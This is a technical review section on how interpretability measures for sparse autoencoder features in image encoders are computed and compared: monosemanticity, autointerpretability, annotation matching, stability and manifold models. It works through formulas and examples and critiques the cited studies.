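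Some interventions change visual features in the language model and leave the image encoder untouched. Yang and colleagues trained transcoders on the 34 layers of Gemma 3's language model and changed the activation of individual features there. They report that features combining visual and semantic concepts appear only in the higher layers, which is a finding about the language model. Edits like theirs take effect after the SigLIP encoder has run, so they can change the answer about a photograph of a dog without changing any of the vectors the encoder produced for it.

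## Measuring whether learned features are interpretable

An SAE returns a full dictionary whether or not people can interpret its directions. Researchers can inspect a few features by hand, but they need measurements to compare dictionaries with thousands of features. The usual measurements cover four separate properties, and a useless dictionary can score perfectly on any one of the first three.

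| Property | Usual measure | A useless dictionary with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate reconstruction | $R^2$ | The encoder's own coordinates and their negatives |
| Sparsity | Number of active features per input | One direction for every training image |
| Stability | Similarity of the dictionaries from two training runs | Any list of directions fixed in advance |
| Agreement with human concepts | No agreed measure | – |

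The last property is what people usually mean by "interpretable", and it is the hardest to measure.

### The monosemanticity score

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al.) proposes a score that needs no labels. If a feature responds to a single concept, the images that activate it strongly should resemble one another. The score uses a large set of new images and weights each one by how strongly it activates the feature, because some features are much more specialised than others and no fixed number of top images suits them all.

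Let $a_i$ be the feature's activation on image $i$, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between images $i$ and $j$ according to a different encoder. As a weighted average over pairs, the score is

$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}a_i a_j\,s_{ij}}{\sum_{i\neq j}a_i a_j}.$$

Suppose a feature activates at 1 and 0.8 on two dogs and at 0.1 on a car. The dogs have a similarity of 0.9 with each other, and each has a similarity of 0.2 with the car. The pair of dogs gets a weight of 0.8 and the other two pairs get 0.1 and 0.08, so the score is $0.756/0.98=0.77$.

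The score depends on which images the second encoder represents as similar. The "ocean blue" feature that Yan and colleagues found was active for many kinds of object, so it might well score badly even though anyone could name it. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a feature matches its label. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) looked for the SAE feature that best matched the label "sports ball". The four images that activated it most were all tennis scenes, which probably resemble each other enough for a high monosemanticity score. But only one of the four had the label and at least one showed no ball, so the feature is a poor detector of balls even though it is fairly consistent.

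### Captions, an explainer and a simulator

A good description of a feature should let someone predict where the feature will be active. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, turn this idea into a score for image encoders. They adapt the autointerpretability score (AIS) from research on language models:

1. Train an SAE on the encoder's patch tokens.
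2. Divide each image into a 4 by 4 grid. The vision-language model LLaVA 1.5 describes the textures, shapes and colours in each of the 16 cells.
3. Average the feature's activation over the patches in each cell, and convert it to a whole number from 0 to 10.
4. Take the ten images with the highest average activation. A language model, the *explainer*, receives the captions and activations from five of them and writes one sentence about what activates the feature.
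5. A *simulator*, here the same language model, receives that sentence and the captions of the other five images, along with those of five random images. It predicts the activation in all 160 cells.

The AIS is the Pearson correlation between the predictions $p_i$ and the true activations $t_i$:

$$\mathrm{AIS}=\frac{\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)(t_i-\bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(t_i-\bar t)^2}}.$$

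A correlation ignores scale, so predictions of 9 where the truth is 5 do no harm if the cells are in the right order.

One feature was described as "green vegetation" and had an AIS of 0.76. In the explainer's data, however, its activation was 6 for a cell of blue and white sky, 5 for a grassy field, and 3 for cells with feathers. The feature may instead respond to whatever surrounds a bird.

A rough description can score this well partly because half of the test images are random. Suppose activations average 5 in the top images and 1 in the random ones, with a standard deviation of 1.5 within each group. Predicting only the group averages, without identifying where in an image the feature is active, would then give a correlation of $2/\sqrt{2^2+1.5^2}=0.8$.

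Chiaburu and colleagues compared the language model with people on two features, one for tree branches and one for water. Of 21 participants, 16 gave usable answers. Participants saw the images instead of captions and used a scale from 0 to 2. The model's AIS was 0.66 for branches and 0.88 for water, while the participants' averages were 0.51 and 0.63. Across the 14 images on which the feature was active somewhere, the model's and participants' scores correlated at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

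This suggests that the same images were easy for the model and the participants. It can't show that the AIS ranks features as people would, because there were only two features, and both stood for things that are easy to name.

### Do the measures agree?

The main experiment covered three encoders (DINOv2, a ViT classifier and SigLIP) and three datasets: the bird photographs of CUB-200-2011, 100 classes of ImageNet, and the pictures of single objects in Caltech 101. For each combination of encoder and dataset, Chiaburu and colleagues trained three kinds of SAE, each with 12,288 features. The third kind, MP-SAE, picks one direction at a time, subtracts its contribution and repeats this 100 times. They scored 200 features in each of the 27 SAEs. The ranges below cover the nine combinations for each kind of SAE.

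| SAE | Active features per patch | $R^2$ | Monosemanticity | AIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50% | 0.93 to 0.99 | 0.003 to 0.106 | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.002 to 0.058 | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| MP-SAE | 0.8% | 0.89 to 0.99 | 0.0004 to 0.015 | 0.28 to 0.43 |

They also computed three measures of the dictionary's structure. *Coherence* is the highest cosine similarity between any two directions. The *OOD score* is one minus the cosine between a direction and the nearest real patch token, averaged over directions. *Connectivity* is the share of feature pairs that are ever active in the same image.

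Chiaburu and colleagues call a correlation high if it is beyond ±0.6. Only sparsity, coherence and the OOD score were highly correlated with one another. Sparser dictionaries had higher coherence, although in SAE theory codes should be sparse and coherence low. Neither the AIS nor the monosemanticity score had a high correlation with any other measure. The correlation between those two, calculated from the published averages, is about −0.33.

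The reconstruction result seems solid. Every dictionary had an $R^2$ of at least 0.89, while the AIS ranged from near zero to 0.43, so good reconstruction clearly doesn't guarantee features that are easy to describe. The other disagreements are harder to interpret.

The ReLU and TopK dictionaries are hardly sparse, using about 6,100 and 2,400 features per patch, respectively, to rebuild vectors of 384 or 768 numbers. The ReLU dictionaries may not have learned much. Their coherence is 0.2111 for both ViT and SigLIP on all three datasets, and six separately learned dictionaries would be unlikely to match by chance. That value is also close to the coherence of 12,288 random directions in 768 dimensions, so training may have hardly moved the directions from a shared starting point.

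Some of the measures also varied little across the dictionaries, which limited how much they could correlate with anything. Connectivity was exactly 1 in 23 of the 27 dictionaries. Sparsity took roughly three values, one for each kind of SAE, so its correlations mostly compare three groups rather than 27 independent cases.

The monosemanticity scores have a more specific problem. Chiaburu and colleagues divide the weighted sum by the number of all pairs instead of by the total weight. In the example with two dogs and a car, this gives 0.25 instead of 0.77. Adding 97 images on which the feature is inactive would lower their score to 0.00015 but leave the weighted average unchanged. A feature that is active on 1% of images can't score above 0.0001, however similar those images are. Chiaburu and colleagues put the scores in the original paper, by Pach and colleagues, at roughly 0.1 to 0.6. Sparse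 features could hardly reach such values with this formula, so Pach and colleagues presumably divide by the total weight.

This probably explains why the scores are so low, and why they fall from ReLU to TopK to MP-SAE for every encoder and dataset. It may also explain what Chiaburu and colleagues present as a conflict between the measures. On CUB, DINOv2's original final-layer coordinates scored higher than SAE features on monosemanticity (0.060 against 0.050) but lower on the AIS (0.28 against 0.35). The original coordinates vary for every image, so nearly every pair gets some weight. Their monosemanticity score was also almost the same in all four layers tested, as expected if it mostly reflects how similar any two bird photographs are.

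### What the captions and the grid leave out

A low AIS can mean that the feature has no clear meaning, but it can also result from limitations of the captioner, the explainer or the simulator. Shuffling the captions lowered the average score for one dictionary from 0.35 to −0.01, so the captions contain useful information. But LLaVA was instructed to describe only textures, shapes and colours, so something like the "Brazil" feature of Stevens and colleagues would be hard to predict from its captions, even if people recognised it at once.

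Averaging over a coarse grid also weakens the signal from small details. DINOv2 has 256 patches per image here, so each cell in the 4 by 4 grid averages 16 of them. If a feature has an activation of 8 on the one patch that shows a letter and 0 on the other 15, the cell gets 0.5. Choosing both the features and the images by average activation also favours features that cover large areas, such as water or foliage. A finer grid would preserve small details, but the captioner would have to describe crops that are probably too small to recognise. Chiaburu and colleagues chose 4 by 4 as a compromise after several tries.

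For the same dictionary, the average AIS was 0.20 when the judge was a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma, 0.35 with the 12-billion version, and 0.33 with the 26-billion version. AIS values from different judges are therefore not directly comparable. A judge given the images themselves, as in the prediction test of Gu and colleagues, wouldn't need captions.

### Comparing features with annotations

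Klotz and colleagues instead compare features with existing human labels for images. The labels come from CUB, which covers 312 attributes of birds, such as a striped breast, and COCO, which marks 80 kinds of object in everyday scenes. The SAEs had 128 to 4,096 features and were trained on the final class tokens of CLIP's ViT-L/14 and a small DINOv2.

The comparison treats a feature as present in an image whenever its activation is above zero. If a feature is active on $TP$ images with the label and $FP$ images without it, and misses $FN$ images with the label, its match is

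$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,TP}{(1+\beta^2)\,TP+\beta^2 FN+FP}.$$

At $\beta=1$, misses and false alarms count equally. A lower $\beta$ makes misses count for less, which is useful when several features can together cover a label. Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP) picks the feature with the highest $F_{0.5}$, removes the images it covers from the target, and finds the best match for the remaining target images. It stops after three features, or earlier if the combined $F_1$ no longer improves.

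Suppose images 1 to 4 have the label:

| Feature | Active on images | $F_1$ | $F_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

Choosing by $F_1$ gives C, which covers every labelled image, so $F_1$ stays at 0.80. Choosing by $F_{0.5}$ gives A and then B, which together are active on images 1 to 5 and have a combined $F_1$ of 0.89.

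FBMP combines features with OR, so the label counts as detected if any chosen feature is active. (The printed formula for the final score has AND, but the algorithm uses OR.) OR works when different features cover different examples of a concept. It doesn't suit an example from Klotz and colleagues, in which one feature responds to stripes, another responds to bellies, and the label requires both. OR would detect the label for every striped bird and every visible belly.

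A match could still be a coincidence of the data, so they also tested the features on edited photographs. An image generator changed one attribute of a bird, such as a solid breast to a spotted one, or removed one object from a scene. After checking, they kept 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs. (Reviewers later rejected about 11% of a sample of bird pairs that an automatic check had passed, so some bad edits remain.) The *TAPAScore* is

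$$\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the average change, after the edit, in whether the features matched to an attribute are active. If the "spotted" features switch on in half of the pairs and the "solid" features switch off in 40%, with no changes the other way, the score is $0.5-(-0.4)=0.9$.

Klotz and colleagues then replaced the trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. The matching scores dropped clearly and the TAPAScore fell almost to zero, but the monosemanticity score hardly changed. This is understandable on CUB, where any two bird photographs are fairly similar, but a dictionary's average monosemanticity score still needs an untrained baseline for comparison. The same comparison would be useful for the AIS of the ReLU dictionaries that may have stayed close to random.

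Larger dictionaries offer more chances of an accidental match, so the main results subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. Matching with several features beat matching with one for every kind of SAE. For CLIP on CUB, the best dictionary size was 256 for the Matryoshka SAE, 512 for BatchTopK, 2,048 for TopK and 4,096 for a version with a learned threshold for each feature. With TopK, however, the TAPAScore peaked at a small size and then fell sharply while the matching score kept rising. On COCO, the TAPAScore also declined at larger sizes for every kind except Matryoshka.

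Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, but that advice may not apply to SAEs trained on much more data. CUB has only about 6,000 training images, each providing a single class token, which is little data for training a dictionary of 4,096 features. With BatchTopK and Matryoshka, reconstruction of CUB test images got worse as the dictionary grew, which suggests overfitting. COCO is larger and showed no such problem with reconstruction, so the decline in interpretability there is better evidence for moderate sizes. With DINOv2, that decline was milder on both datasets.

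The annotations also limit what such a test can find. CUB's attributes describe birds, so none of them match the "branches" and "water" features from the user study, even though participants could name both. Labels can be narrower than a feature. For "orange upperparts", three of the four images that most activated the matched features showed birds with orange underparts, so the features seem to represent the colour but not its location on the bird. Some labels were wrong, including one on a bird with a visibly striped breast. Purple underparts are so rare that none of the four top images showed them. A feature without a match may therefore be meaningless, or it may represent something nobody annotated.

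### Stability across training runs

A feature can match a label well and still be missing from the next dictionary trained on the same data. To measure this, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, pair up the directions of two dictionaries in the way that makes them most similar. With $n$ unit-length directions in each dictionary, and $\pi$ ranging over the possible pairings, the stability is

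$$\max_\pi\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}'_{\pi(i)} .$$

If one run gives $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and another gives $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, the best pairing has cosines of 0.6 and 1, so the stability is 0.8.

TopK dictionaries with 2,000 directions, trained on DINOv2's patch tokens, had a stability of 0.54 when only the random seed changed. Fel and colleagues take this to mean, as a first approximation, that half the concepts stay the same and the rest are new. But stability is an average over pairs of directions, so the same value could equally come from 2,000 pairs that each have a cosine near 0.54.

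Their remedy is to keep the dictionary close to real activations. They first group the activations into 32,000 clusters and store the cluster centres as the rows of a matrix $C$. The dictionary is then

$$D=WC+\Lambda .$$

Each row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that add up to one, so each row of $WC$ is a weighted average of cluster centres and lies in their convex hull. The correction $\Lambda$ allows departures from the hull up to a small fixed size. The method is called A-SAE without this correction and RA-SAE with it.

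| Measure on DINOv2 | TopK | RA-SAE |
|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ (higher is better) | 89.5% | 89.3% |
| Stability (higher is better) | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| OOD score (lower is better) | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Coherence (lower is better) | 0.73 | 0.97 |

RA-SAE is much more stable than TopK and reconstructs almost as well. Its low OOD score follows almost directly from the constraint. Its higher coherence means that at least two directions are now near-copies of each other. The stable rank, a related measure, was 5.9 for RA-SAE and 142 for TopK, so much more of RA-SAE's dictionary lies along a single shared axis. Directions with a common component are somewhat similar even when paired wrongly, which may account for a little of the gain in stability.

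The initial dictionary may matter more. In the published pseudocode, it consists of the first cluster centres in $C$. If all the runs used the same $C$, they started with the same dictionary, so the constraint may not be the only reason their final dictionaries were close together.

A stable dictionary could be consistently wrong, so Fel and colleagues compared its directions with the vectors a classifier uses for its classes. For a ViT and a dictionary of about 32,000 directions, the average cosine similarity between a class vector and the closest direction was 0.29 with TopK and 0.50 with RA-SAE. Similarity to the class vectors is better evidence than stability alone that the directions matter to the network.

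### Are concepts single directions?

The measures so far mostly assume that a concept corresponds to a direction. Chiaburu and colleagues challenge a form of the linear representation hypothesis in which an activation is a sparse sum of nearly orthogonal directions, each matching a concept that people understand. Such directions may exist even if an SAE fails to find them, so a poor SAE doesn't refute the hypothesis. Klotz and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each CUB attribute on the original embeddings, and these classifiers matched the labels much better than any SAE did. So a single direction can separate the images well for many attributes, although the encoder may not use that direction.

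Some of the strongest evidence that single directions can represent objects comes from tests on known objects. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, such as different gems, drawn from sets of 9 to 20. They gave the dictionary as many directions as there were objects and tested whether a threshold on one feature could detect a given object. For SigLIP, accuracy was 96% with A-SAE and 83% with TopK. With 20 objects, a feature that is never active already gets 80%, so the gap between the methods is larger than it looks. One direction per object was therefore enough for nearly perfect detection, even with four objects in each image.

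The WordNet comparison by Olson and colleagues provides support from ordinary photographs, since far more SAE features than random directions matched a whole group of classes. Features that respond to only one class may inflate the total because they automatically get full coverage, but this doesn't explain the whale and warship features.

The case against comes from concepts that vary. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, propose that an activation is a sum of points from a few low-dimensional shapes, or manifolds:

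$$\mathbf{x}=\sum_{i\in S}\mathbf{m}_i,\qquad \mathbf{m}_i\in\mathcal{M}_i .$$

$S$ lists the concepts present, and the position of $\mathbf{m}_i$ on the shape $\mathcal{M}_i$ gives the version of the concept, such as the orientation of a curve. The simplest such shape is a single direction.

In tests on artificial activations built from lines, circles, spheres and similar shapes, a single block of a block-sparse dictionary recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in a shape, while a TopK feature recovered about 53%. The TopK score was bound to be low, because one direction can recover at most half of the variation in a circle. The tests show what SAEs would miss if the proposal were right, but they don't show that it is right.

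More relevant evidence comes from DINOv3, where Fel and colleagues measured how compactly each kind of dictionary describes real activations to a given accuracy. Suppose a concept always uses the same four of 4,096 directions. Identifying the four directions separately takes about 43 bits, while identifying one of 1,024 four-direction blocks takes 10. Both descriptions must also give the strength of each direction. Blocks shorten the description only if their directions tend to be active together. All three block designs gave shorter descriptions than ordinary SAEs, and the concepts typically had two to four dimensions.

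They also re-examined the curve detectors of InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Earlier work had treated these as separate neurons for curves of different orientations. The block dictionary placed the curves on one continuous shape that all of those neurons read from, so a list of single directions would have hidden how the neurons are related.

These results are largely compatible with the collage test. One direction may be enough to detect a gem, while representing its lighting or orientation takes more than one. In the block model, an activation is still a sum of contributions from separate concepts, but each contribution can have more than one dimension. The evidence from real networks comes from DINOv3, InceptionV1 and the image generator SDXL, so the typical number of dimensions per concept could differ in CLIP or SigLIP.
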